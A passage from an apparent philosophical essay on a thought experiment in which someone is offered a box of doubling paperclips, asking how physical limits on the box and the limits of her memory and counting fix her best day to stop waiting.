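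If we apply our physics to the box as well, the owner's memory hardly matters. A box of one-gram paperclips runs out of matter after at most 185 days, which an 8-bit counter can count. A counter of about 405 bits is enough even for the agent that needs only one more bit of storage a day. In both cases the improvements end long before a human mind would have to stop counting. If we suspend physics for both the box and its owner, she has no longest wait and no best day. The limits of her mind determine her best day only if physics applies to her but not to the box.

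The mixed case is less artificial than it sounds, though. Anyone offered such a box would know far more about the limits of their own memory than about how much matter the universe contains. They might give some credence to physics that lets the box double forever, but very little to the idea that they could count forever.
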